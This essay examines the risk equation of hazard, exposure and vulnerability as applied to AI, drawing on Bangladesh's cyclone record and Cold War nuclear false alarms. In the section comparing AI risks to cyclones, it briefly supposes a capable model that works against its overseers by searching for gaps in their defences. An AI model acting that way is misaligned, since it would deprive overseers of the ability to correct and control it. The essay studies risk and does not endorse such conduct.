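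Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. Their experts give a best guess and a range for each number, but the range expresses uncertainty about the average, not how much a single year can differ from it. They say this probably underestimates total risk when rare, extreme events cause much of the damage, and they recommend modelling such events separately. They can account for shared causes, such as an attacker's skill, by adding them to the model, but only if someone has thought of them.

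The obvious remedy for the shared flaw is for hospitals to use different programs. This would not reduce the average number of shutdowns, because it would not lower the number of attacks, the share that get through or the chance that a given hospital fails. Variety is a property of the hospital system as a whole, not of any single hospital. The equation therefore works least well for some of the measures that matter most to systemic safety.

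### Separate factors and an emergent property

Hendrycks and Mazeika express risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, but then describe safety as "an emergent property" of a complex sociotechnical system. The idea comes from the engineer Nancy Leveson and fits their distrust of root causes. If safety belongs to the whole system and not to any one part, it is odd to assess the three factors separately and then multiply them.

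Hendrycks and Mazeika's warning about "×" removes some of the tension. If the sign stands for any kind of interaction, the equation does not imply that the factors are independent, and it is compatible with attackers who adapt and hospitals that fail together. But under that reading, the equation cannot be used for arithmetic. Hendrycks and Mazeika are not entirely consistent about this, because they suggest combining hazards into an expected risk and infer a limitless risk from an ability to cope of zero, and both steps require actual multiplication and division.

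I think the two views fit together if the equation is an approximation for small changes. A hospital that repairs its software slightly faster will probably not change how criminals behave, so its managers can reasonably multiply the equation's terms. A government planning to replace the software in every hospital should not rely on that calculation, because attackers will notice and the new software may introduce a new shared flaw. Most proposals for making AI safer are meant to be large changes, like the government's plan.

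Even if the equation is only a checklist, it still directs attention to people and measures that a narrower question would miss. The exercises in *Risk Decomposition* also include a two-factor version for the icy road, the probability of a crash times its severity. Someone using that version could easily think of grit and forget that drivers can stay at home, because the probability covers both. The checklist also usually shows correctly whether a change raises or lowers the risk. But it cannot rank the options, so it cannot provide the comparison of £5 million with £50 million, which was the most useful part of the worked example.

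Hendrycks and Mazeika also offer a questionnaire in which researchers describe how their work bears on risks to humanity's survival. Researchers list the hazards, vulnerabilities or failures their work affects directly, and separately the contributing factors it affects in a diffuse way. Hendrycks and Mazeika fill it in for a paper on adversarial training, which makes a model more robust by training it on inputs designed to fool it. They list reduced vulnerability among the direct effects, and cheaper safety features and a better safety culture among the diffuse ones. The questionnaire requires no multiplication and has a place for effects that do not fit the equation. Strangely, the question on direct effects does not mention exposure.

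Lawyers have also adapted the idea. In *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025) start from the four-part risk model of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change: hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. Their example is an AI system that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. The hazards include poor training data and the difficulty of seeing how the system works. Legal principles, such as equality and the right to a defence, are exposed to these hazards. Ethnicity, poverty and lack of education can make people vulnerable, and the response consists of measures that counter the hazards. They also list "extrinsic" risks, such as a lack of effective rules on liability, as a separate category for the system's surroundings. The assessor then uses judgement to weigh the benefits against the risk.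 This suits rights, which have no natural unit of measurement, but two assessors could fill in the same headings and reach opposite conclusions.

### A missing term for how people and machines fit together

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, object that the equation has no term for how well the AI system, its operators and the organisation fit together. The three engineers, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, looked for such a term in the main international standards on risk management, in research on AI risk and in Hendrycks's textbook, but did not find one. They say Hendrycks's terms for exposure and vulnerability reflect the circumstances of the people at risk, but not whether the staff understand the AI system or whether their employer puts speed before safety.

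The proposed solution is to multiply the risk by a new variable, "socio-technical alignment" (STA), which is different from aligning a model's goals. STA is greater than 0 and at most 2. Values below 1 reduce the risk, and values above 1 increase it. STA has three components: how well the technology explains itself, how competent the operators are and how far they trust it, and how good the organisation's safety culture and training are. All three have to be good for STA to fall below 1, so a transparent AI system does not make up for untrained staff.

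Flehmig and colleagues try this out on a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. If hydrogen escapes and its concentration in the air passes a limit, it can catch fire, and an automatic shutdown stops the refuelling. An AI system predicts whether the concentration will pass the limit within 200 seconds, which gives the operators time to act before it does. They compare a basic design with one that adds two safeguards, a monitor for the AI system and a check on its input data.

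In the usual analysis, the safeguards lower the risk by reducing the number of missed warnings. Flehmig and colleagues reply that this is not guaranteed, and that an extra safeguard could even increase the overall risk. Operators may not know how to interpret the monitor if nobody explains it properly. They also have more to understand, and someone has to decide what they should do when the AI system, the monitor and their own experience disagree.

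This is a good point, and it applies to much of AI safety, where the usual reaction to a problem is to add another layer of checking. The variable itself is less convincing because Flehmig and colleagues do not calculate STA for either design. Their case shows that fit could matter, but not how much. They say that the demonstration is not a formal validation and that suitable measures still have to be developed.

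The scale is also odd, because a very good fit can bring the risk close to zero but the worst possible fit can only double it. Bad organisation can surely more than double a risk. When Uber's engineers turned off the emergency brake in their test car, they removed the one thing that would probably have prevented the death. In the earlier example of four layers of defence, time pressure at the company made a thousandfold difference.

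Multiplying by STA can also count the same weakness twice. The usual analysis of the hydrogen system already includes the probability that the operators respond correctly to a warning. If the analyst estimated this for the actual staff, multiplying by STA counts their poor training again. If the estimate was for ideal staff, a correction makes sense, but it should apply only to the steps where people make decisions, not to the whole risk. Flehmig and colleagues concede that the traditional equation can capture sociotechnical factors implicitly, and worry that analysts will neglect them for that reason. Analysts might therefore do better to estimate each probability for the organisation as it really is. That would need no new variable, although a separate line on the form may be the only way to make them do it.

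### Newer attempts to calculate the risk

The most developed calculations concern hacking. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the four-factor method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine security experts estimated how AI would change each factor for one kind of attack, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates on a larger scale. AI systems available in 2025 increased the expected damage for seven of the nine kinds. No single factor was the main reason for the increase in every case.

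That last finding is a reason to separate the factors, because small increases multiply. If AI raised the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack by 20 per cent each, the total expected damage would roughly double, but somebody who looked at only one factor would see little cause for alarm.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and the language models often predicted smaller increases in those quantities than the humans did. In a small test of the method, the researchers secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved one reviewer and probabilities for attacks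 without AI, which are easier to check. The researchers publish their figures so that experts can see precisely where they disagree, which seems the best reason to do such calculations at present.

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer formula for AI agents and robots. It multiplies the frequency of a threat by how easily the threat can reach the system, how easily it can exploit a weakness, how severe the result is and how far the damage spreads, then divides by the effectiveness of the controls. Effectiveness is the chance of a catastrophe without the controls divided by the chance with them, which a simulation can estimate. For a warehouse robot with a sensor fault, it was about 1.5, which means that the controls cut the chance of a catastrophe by about a third. The overall risk score was about 2.6 million. The score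 has no unit, and Karim and colleagues say that such scores are only for comparison.

They account for governance by adding a penalty to the score, whereas Flehmig and colleagues would multiply the score. The penalty grows with the time the system is likely to spend in a degraded state that nobody can properly observe. Adding it lets a reader see technical failures and poor oversight separately. But the penalty is the same whether the unnoticed fault could scratch a shelf or kill somebody. The effect of a multiplier would grow with the stakes, which seems closer to how poor oversight does harm.

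The surroundings have no term at all in the newest formula. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose software that watches an AI system in use, keeps updating its estimate of the risk and adjusts the system when the risk gets too high. They define risk as expected harm and stress that it depends on where and how people use the system. To make the calculation manageable, they then split it into three parts that add up:

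Risk ≈ risk from data + risk from hardware + risk from the model

Banerjee and Raju do not claim that the three parts are causally independent, and they call the split a "deliberately restricted first approximation". It leaves out human oversight, the context of use, outside tools and other AI systems, though each could become a term later.

Until somebody adds those terms, the software could make the wrong repair. It infers the three risks from how the AI system and its environment interact, but it can attribute them only to data, hardware or the model. If a hospital cut its night staff and accidents increased because nobody checked the AI system's advice, the software would probably treat the model as riskier and restrict or replace it, while the hospital remained short of staff.

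## Cyclones in Bangladesh

Disaster researchers used the risk equation for floods, storms and earthquakes long before anyone applied it to AI. The coast of Bangladesh is a good example of what the equation can explain, because severe cyclones have kept striking it while the country has changed a great deal.

A tropical cyclone is the same kind of storm as a hurricane or a typhoon. Most people killed by cyclones in Bangladesh die in the storm surge, which is seawater that the wind pushes onto the land. The Bay of Bengal narrows towards Bangladesh like a funnel, the tides are large, and much of the coast is low and flat, so a surge can flood whole islands.

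### Four storms

The table below compares four cyclones. The figures for 1970, when Bangladesh was still East Pakistan, come from *The deadliest tropical cyclone in history?* (1971), by the meteorologists Frank and Husain. For 1991, the death toll comes from the UN's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015*, and the population comes from *Increasing the provision of mental health care for vulnerable, disaster-affected people*. The figures for 2007 come from the Government of Bangladesh's *Cyclone Sidr in Bangladesh* (2008). Those for 2020 come from *Cyclone Amphan Joint Needs Assessment* (2020), by the Needs Assessment Working Group, which consists of government bodies and aid agencies.

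| Storm | Strength | People in its path | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 (Bhola) | Winds of about 185 km/h; water about 6 m above mean sea level, at high tide | 4.7 million affected | About 300,000 |
| 1991 (Gorky) | Winds of about 240 km/h | Over 13 million living in the affected areas | About 139,000 |
| 2007 (Sidr) | Winds of up to 240 km/h; surge of up to 6 m, at low tide | About 9 million affected | 3,406, with 1,001 missing |
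| 2020 (Amphan) | Winds of 60–90 km/h in the worst-hit Bangladeshi districts | 2.6 million affected | 26 |

Nobody counted how many people the water could have reached, so the third column uses the nearest available numbers. Each source counts differently. For 2020, the Office of the UN Resident Coordinator, Bangladesh, gives 10 million people affected instead of 2.6 million. Death tolls are also uncertain. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) puts the 1970 toll between 300,000 and 500,000. For 1991, Chowdhury, Choudhury and colleagues estimated only about 67,000 deaths in *Cyclone Aftermath*. They had found that the government's figure for one island was roughly double their own, and they applied the same correction to the whole country, which is a large extrapolation.

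The fall in deaths is much larger than these disagreements. Dividing deaths by the number of people in the third column gives 1 death for every 16 people in 1970, 1 in 94 in 1991, 1 in 2,000 in 2007 (counting the missing as dead) and 1 in 100,000 in 2020.

### Warnings that people did not believe

The 1970 cyclone killed many people. Frank and Husain report an estimate that over 90 per cent of people in the disaster area knew about the storm, but that under 1 per cent took refuge in stronger buildings. Forecasters had radar and satellite pictures but could not measure a cyclone's strength before it reached the coast, so they issued their highest warning, "Great Danger", for storm after storm. Most of these storms turned out much milder than expected, which led to alarm fatigue along the coast. Frank and Husain wanted aircraft to fly into the storms and measure them, so that forecasters could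 reserve the highest warning for the worst ones.

In 1972 the government and the Red Crescent set up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme, in which volunteers chosen by their villages pass on warnings and help people leave. *Hazard Warnings and Compliance with Evacuation Orders* (Paul, 2008) reports that by 2007 the programme had more than 42,000 volunteers, a third of them women, and that the volunteers had megaphones, hand sirens and radios.

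The volunteers did not immediately overcome disbelief. Nearly three-quarters of the people Chowdhury and colleagues surveyed after the 1991 storm had heard the warning, but at least three-quarters had not believed that a major cyclone would hit their area. They had reasons to doubt it, because forecasters had issued a "great danger" signal about every other year since 1980, although the last big cyclone on the island of Kutubdia had come in 1960. Many people also considered late April a safe season. The air force and navy apparently thought the same, since they left aircraft and ships unsecured despite repeated warnings on radio and television.

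By 2007 far more people were willing to move. Three million left their homes before Cyclone Sidr arrived, and half of them went to shelters. A warning lowers exposure only if people believe it and have somewhere to go, so the shelters may also have made the warnings more effective.

### Shelters, embankments and trees

Cyclone shelters are sturdy raised buildings that keep people above the surge. *Risk factors for mortality in the Bangladesh cyclone of 1991* (Bern and colleagues, 1993) reports a survey of 1,123 people, in which nearly 22 per cent of those who did not reach a brick or concrete building had died. People inside such buildings generally survive. Yet Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that deaths in the places they studied would have been only a fifth higher without the official shelters. There were too few shelters, and about 75,000 people took refuge in ordinary houses, schools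 and offices instead. In the worst-hit places, building a shelter cost about $80 for each death it prevented.

A shelter lowers exposure by keeping people out of the water's reach, while replacing a straw house with a brick one lowers vulnerability. Official statistics still count someone who spends the night in a shelter as affected, so a successful evacuation makes the population look less vulnerable. Part of the decline in vulnerability that researchers report is therefore a decline in exposure.

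Embankments also lower exposure when they hold. Bangladesh has built about 4,000 km of them since 1960, at first to keep salt water off crops. In 2007 the surge rose above the embankments around low-lying farmland, and Paul describes most of those facing the sea as badly dilapidated. Embankments can also give false comfort, as in 1991, when a few residents stayed at home partly because they trusted the embankment to hold back any surge. The government has also been planting coastal forests since the 1960s, which reduce the hazard itself by weakening the wind and the surge before they reach people.

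Other changes had little to do with cyclones. The *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* attributes part of the drop in deaths to better education, health care and sanitation, and to falling poverty. Chowdhury and colleagues found that women had died 42 per cent more often than men in 1991, that nearly three-quarters of the dead were children under 15, and that adults who could not read were more likely to die than those who could. They all faced the same storm, so the differences must come from their bodies and circumstances. Some of the changes also help people after a storm. By 1991 almost everyone the researchers met in the affected villages knew how to treat watery diarrhoea with rehydration solution, which probably saved lives in the following weeks.

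### How much of the fall was luck

*Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh* (Haque, Hashizume and colleagues, 2012) reports that cyclone deaths fell more than a hundredfold between 1970 and 2007, and attributes the fall mainly to better defences. This comparison uses the highest estimate for 1970. With Frank and Husain's estimate of 300,000 deaths, the fall is about seventyfold.

Chance alone can produce a difference nearly that large. In October 1960 a cyclone about as strong as the 1970 storm killed just over 5,000 people in East Pakistan, about a sixtieth as many as in 1970. The country's defences had changed little between the two storms. Frank and Husain attribute the difference to the tide, which was low in 1960 and high in 1970. The tide is probably not the whole explanation, because the surges they list are similar, at 15 to 20 feet in 1960 and 18 to 20 feet in 1970. More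 people than usual were also exposed in 1970, because many workers had come to the islands for the rice harvest.

Bangladesh was lucky with Sidr in similar ways. The storm arrived at low tide and first struck the Sundarbans, the world's largest mangrove forest, which weakened the wind and the surge. Weather Underground notes that this is also the least populated stretch of the coast. Amphan is an even weaker test. It made landfall in India, and 17 of the 26 people it killed in Bangladesh died under falling trees. Three died when a boat capsized, and only one other death was recorded as a drowning. The evacuation of 2.4 million people was impressive, but the storm does not show how many of them would have survived a surge like the one in 1970.

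Better evidence for the defences comes from Myanmar, where Cyclone Nargis struck in May 2008, less than six months after Sidr. Its winds exceeded 200 km/h, and it killed about 140,000 people. That was roughly 1 in 17 of those seriously affected, close to the rate in East Pakistan in 1970. According to Haque and colleagues, an international warning had gone out several days earlier, but the authorities did little to pass it on or prepare. Tide and track differed in this comparison too, so it is only suggestive.

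A rough calculation also suggests that the shelters saved many lives. If 2 per cent of the 1.5 million people who sheltered from Sidr would otherwise have died, the shelters prevented 30,000 deaths, about seven times the actual toll. The 2 per cent is a guess, though it is less than a tenth of the death rate among people without solid shelter in the 1991 survey. Haque and colleagues concede that no scientific evidence shows the precise effect of shelters, embankments or awareness campaigns. It seems likely that Bangladesh's efforts cut deaths severalfold, and that luck accounts for much of the rest of the seventyfold fall.

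### The record in other countries

Studies of many countries average out some of this luck. Formetta and Feyen (2019), in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, divided deaths from floods, storms, drought and extreme temperatures by the number of people exposed. The global average death rate fell by a factor of 6.5 between the 1980s and 2007–2016, and the rate of economic loss fell almost fivefold. Vulnerability fell as countries grew richer, most steeply in the poorest countries. The fall in the death rate is much smaller than seventyfold, but it is a large improvement for people who could do almost nothing about the weather.

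Even global averages depend on a few very deadly storms. WMO's *World's deadliest tropical cyclone was 50 years ago* counts 779,324 deaths from tropical cyclones over five decades. The 1991 storm in Bangladesh and the 2008 storm in Myanmar caused more than a third of them, so a decade without such a storm can be mistaken for progress.

Death tolls also leave out people who die later. *Cyclone exposure and mortality risk of children under 5 years old* attributes about 850,000 deaths of young children to cyclones in 34 low- and middle-income countries between 2000 and 2020. This is a statistical estimate rather than a count of recorded deaths, but it exceeds the WMO's toll for people of all ages worldwide over a much longer period. Dirty water and disrupted health services are likely causes. If the estimate is even roughly right, the ability to cope deserves more attention than immediate deaths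 alone would suggest.

### From acts of nature to vulnerability

In the 1970s some researchers began to object to the phrase "natural disaster". O'Keefe, Westgate and Wisner made the case in *Taking the naturalness out of natural disasters*, a 1976 article in *Nature*. Large disasters seemed to have become more frequent over the previous half-century, but there was no sign that the earth or the climate had changed enough to explain it. They concluded that disasters had increased because people had become more vulnerable, especially in poor countries, where they had little choice about where and how they lived. Better reporting may explain part of the increase, but their main point doesn't depend on the trend, because an earthquake causes a disaster only where there are people it can harm.

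In 1979 a group of experts convened by the United Nations' disaster relief office turned this thinking into a formula, in which total risk is the product of the hazard, the "elements at risk" (such as people and buildings) and their vulnerability. Later versions use the term "exposure" for the elements at risk. In *Reducing Disaster Risk* (2004), the UN Development Programme used a similar formula to compare countries. It found that countries with low human development had 11 per cent of the people exposed to natural hazards but over 53 per cent of the recorded deaths.

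### Boring apocalypses

The legal scholars Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) brought the formula into the study of existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's potential. Their paper *Governing Boring Apocalypses* argued that the field paid too much attention to spectacular hazards, such as a pandemic or a misaligned superintelligence, and too little to what makes a civilisation fragile. A fragile enough civilisation might collapse after a series of minor shocks. Like Hendrycks and Mazeika four years later, they did not intend the formula for literal calculation.

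They sort vulnerabilities and exposures by how people come to have them. The examples in the table are theirs.

| Origin | Vulnerability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Existence itself | Constant need for food, water and air | Living on a planet that asteroids can hit |
| Failure to act, or an indirect effect of something else | No system for deflecting asteroids | Extreme climate change |
| Careless action, or a direct effect of something else | Centralised, uniform power grids | Deforestation |
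| Intention | Software flaws that intelligence services keep secret | Nuclear weapons kept as a deterrent |

They further divide the vulnerabilities in the two middle rows into built ones, such as a power grid, institutional ones, such as a lack of international crisis management, and cultural ones, such as public distrust of the authorities. The purpose is to find where law and policy can help. For example, laws can't remove the need for air, but a government can tell its intelligence service to report software flaws.

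The categories are loose. Liu and colleagues list AI as an indirect exposure and "apocalyptic" AI as an intended vulnerability, though most people would call both hazards. Nuclear weapons appear as an exposure for similar reasons. The typology is more useful for finding neglected problems than for deciding which factor a problem belongs to.

Liu and colleagues' warning is more important than their typology. If policymakers deal only with hazards, they may believe the danger has passed when society is as fragile as before. A neat technical remedy, such as their example of a subsidy for technical AI safety research, can also give policymakers an excuse to avoid harder reforms. Work on hazards could therefore leave humanity more susceptible overall. Liu and colleagues do not document a case of this happening. The residents who trusted their embankment in 1991 are a small example of the mechanism,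 but it would take much more evidence to show that alignment research has made governments complacent.

Liu and colleagues also allow an exception for hazards so overwhelming that vulnerability and exposure would hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable. The only remedy for those is to deal with the hazard itself. They call work on aligning a superintelligence worthwhile and necessary, but argue that AI could contribute to a catastrophe in many other ways, including through much less capable systems.

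### Which AI risks resemble a cyclone

Bangladesh supports the 2021 argument in that people prevented many deaths without stopping the storms. Almost all the effort went into reducing exposure and vulnerability because, apart from planting trees, nobody could do much about the hazard. An AI company, by contrast, can retrain its model, delay it or decide not to build it. The cyclone record therefore shows that work on the surroundings can succeed, but not that it is better than work on the hazard when both are possible.

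Cyclones are also easier to defend against than many AI risks because, unlike hackers, they don't adapt. They also recur, which gives Bangladesh chances to learn. According to its government, a severe cyclone strikes almost every three years, and the worst ones led to reforms: a better warning service after 1960, volunteers and shelters after 1970, and plans for another 2,000 shelters after 2007. Hundreds of thousands of people died in the process, and a country can learn this way only from hazards that leave it able to make such reforms.

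Ordinary malfunctions are the AI risk most like a cyclone. A model that reads medical scans will get some rare cases wrong, but its errors are not aimed at the least careful doctors, and many hospitals can learn from them. During a breakdown at a company whose model thousands of businesses rely on, staff who can still do the work by hand serve much the same purpose as a cyclone shelter.

AI-assisted fraud and hacking are less like cyclones. They happen constantly, so defenders get plenty of practice, but so do attackers. A war that leaders start on bad advice from an AI system might involve no attacker, but such wars are too rare to provide much of a record. A capable model that works against its overseers is least like a cyclone, because it could search for gaps in their defences and they might not get a second chance after the first serious failure.

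Even when an AI risk recurs, a single company may not encounter it often enough to be prepared. When the 1991 cyclone hit Kutubdia, the island had gone 31 years without a major cyclone, and its people had good reason to doubt the warning. Bangladesh as a whole had seen several in that time. An AI company that relies on its own record may be as unprepared as the island was, but companies could pool their experience by reporting accidents and near misses to one another.

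Maintenance also suffers during long gaps between cyclones. According to figures Paul cites, about 40 per cent of the 3,976 shelters that Bangladesh had built by the mid-1990s later became unusable because of river erosion or neglect. A hospital's plan for working without its AI system could be neglected just as easily if the system ran for ten years without a serious fault.

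## Nuclear false alarms and AI advice to leaders

Wars rarely start by mistake, but near misses are more common. Hendrycks and colleagues base their main analogy on these near misses. They write that nuclear weapons were a dependable technology but became especially unsafe during the Cold War because misunderstanding and political turbulence led to several close calls. They propose AI tools for leaders to prevent the same thing from happening with AI.

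They describe none of the close calls. Some of the best documented were false alarms of missile attack in the United States in 1979 and 1980 and in the Soviet Union in 1983.

### The American warning system

By 1979 the United States had two ways of detecting a missile attack. Satellites picked up the heat of a missile's engine just after launch, and ground radars tracked the missile some minutes later. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), calls the use of two methods a critical feature of the design because each could check the other.

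Most of the data went first to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: the military command centre in the Pentagon, that centre's backup, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. But the satellites and the newer radars that watched for missiles from submarines also sent their data directly to all four command posts, bypassing NORAD's computers.

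An intercontinental missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and a submarine-launched missile might take much less. Officers who saw a sign of an attack therefore held a conference at once and brought in more senior people if the threat seemed real. Hart and Goldwater give these numbers for January 1979 to June 1980.

| Conference | Who took part | Number held |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 |
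| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers at the command posts | 147 |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the President | 0 |

Duty officers thus held about seven conferences a day and had plenty of practice at dismissing false signs of attack. Two of the four threat assessment conferences were called after radars misjudged real objects, one a rocket body falling out of orbit and the other a Soviet training launch that seemed to be heading for the United States. False warnings from NORAD's own computers prompted the other two.

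### The test of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated such an attack, and the simulation had somehow got into the live warning display. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the incident to President Carter in a memo, which Odom forwarded to Carter's national security adviser (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Brown wrote that NORAD staff could not tell straight away that the attack was false, and that the system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

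Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had not detected any, and the satellites had not detected any launches. The officers held a threat assessment conference and concluded less than six minutes after the first alarm that there was no attack.

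The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports that ten fighters took off in the meantime. The aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the President or the defence secretary on board. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft went on alert.

The Archive also quotes a story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House official. William Odom, the aide who later forwarded Brown's memo, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. He rang again to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. Carter would have had three to seven minutes to decide. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling him when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems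 showed no launches.

Gates told this story second-hand, and its date is uncertain. The Archive places it in November 1979, but a call at three in the morning would also fit the alarm of 3 June 1980, which began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington. The length of the November alarm is also unclear. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes, not six, to rule out an attack. A headline in a later National Security Archive posting states that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which contradicts both other accounts.

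Engineers were never able to reproduce the exact failure. Brown banned connecting the test computer to the main system without warning, and NORAD later built a separate test site for $16 million.

### The twos of June 1980

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the next alarms. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the numbers of missiles. In May 1980 NORAD's equipment began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

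Brown described three incidents to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody took action.

On 3 June the display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles and then 200. SAC's staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC nevertheless ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft in less than two minutes and told them to start the engines. It took this precaution even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because bombers on the ground would have had very little time to escape.

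Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screens also began to show 200 missiles. The duty officer called a conference. Soon the screens showed another 220 missiles, all supposedly already landed. According to Hart and Goldwater, everyone was convinced by then that the data were wrong, and the duty officer raised the conference to a threat assessment to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But a threat assessment conference triggered its own precautions. The airborne command post of the US forces in the Pacific prepared to take off, and took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false display.

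NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. On the afternoon of 6 June the fault came back, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Engineers had already changed a program to catch the error, but the change did not work in time. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers dealt with this alarm without a threat assessment conference, although government auditors later listed it as such a conference. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that accounts of the June alarms differ on several such details.

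Officers recognised the June alarms as false because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers on the screens followed no pattern that made sense for an attack, and different command posts had different numbers. NORAD's own screen never showed the false data, because its information came by another route. This was reassuring on the day, but it also meant that NORAD could not see the false data it was sending to others.

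Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was "in no way" close to starting a nuclear war. But the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements could be right, because senior civilian and military leaders would have had to take many more steps to go from starting a bomber's engines to sending it to attack.

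### Petrov and the Soviet satellites

The Soviet alarm came soon after midnight on 26 September 1983. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) recounts that Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was the officer in charge at an early-warning bunker near Moscow. The satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

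He had several reasons. His training had led him to expect an all-out attack, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved The World, Dies At 77* (2017), and five missiles seemed too few. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was fairly new. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that the more reliable ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

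The popular version of the story is that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives reasons to doubt this. The Soviet Union did not plan to launch its missiles on a warning alone. Its procedure went roughly as follows:

1. The early-warning system raised an alarm, and higher command centres evaluated it.
2. If the General Staff accepted the alarm, a duty officer set up a conference call between the political and military leaders.
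3. If the leaders agreed, they sent a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order.
4. The General Staff waited for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders could then order a launch, or decide not to.

The Soviet Union had practical reasons to wait for explosions before launching. Its radars detected missiles too late to leave much time for a decision, and it expected enough of its own missiles to survive an attack to retaliate. So even if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, other people would have had to make the same mistake, and the Soviet Union would not have launched without explosions.

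His decision still mattered, because an alarm like this could have led to a preliminary command, as Chatham House also notes. Podvig thinks the threshold for issuing one was not very high. The command would also have authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. A false alarm could therefore have removed one of the safeguards against a later mistake. It is hard to judge how likely this was, because there are almost no Soviet documents about such incidents and historians depend on memoirs and interviews.

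### How well the analogy fits

The weapons did not malfunction in any of these incidents, which fits the analogy. But the alarms came from problems in the warning systems, not from misunderstanding between governments. The cause was a test on a live system in 1979, a faulty chip and a badly designed message in 1980, and a detection system that misidentified something else as missiles in 1983. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) attributes the American alarms to faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. A chip can fail in any computer, but this failure could send bomber crews to their aircraft because of how NORAD had designed the system around the chip.

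The analogy also depends on which part of the nuclear system the AI model corresponds to. If the model is like a missile, the lesson is that people can misuse or misdirect a dependable machine, whereas if it is like a warning system, the machine itself has to be dependable. The 1983 alarm is the closest to a model flaw, since the Soviet program would have misread the same satellite data on any computer. The 1979 simulation software worked as its makers intended but was connected to the wrong screen. Military forecasting tools would be much more like warning systems than missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an experiment that NORAD helped to lead in 2021 as an example of forecasts that were beginning to use machine learning.

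Political turbulence makes the same alarm more dangerous. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officers might have gone further in 1979 or 1980 if tension with Moscow had been serious or the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. A false alarm could plausibly coincide with a crisis. There were four threat assessment conferences in 18 months, or about one every 137 days. If they occur at random, the chance of at least one during a two-week crisis is about 10 per cent. False warnings did occur during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and hardly anyone knew about them for many years.

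There was also misunderstanding, mostly after the alarms. Five days after the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote secretly to Carter that it had been "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly worried by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders about the warning. Officials had given at least one newspaper that impression, which was false if Gates's story is about the November alarm. The US government replied that Brezhnev's message was inaccurate and unacceptable, and the Soviet government complained about the reply's tone. In 1980, journalists asked whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, and then another American one. A US defence official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

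The two sides also misread each other's strategies. According to Podvig, the United States saw the Soviet missile programme of the 1970s as an attempt to gain a first-strike capability, but the Soviet Union had neither that capability nor a plan to strike first. Soviet leaders never tried to explain that their procedures relied on waiting for an attack. In the autumn of 1983, each side was watching the other's movements closely. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, American intelligence saw fully armed Soviet fighters on alert in East Germany during a NATO exercise that November.

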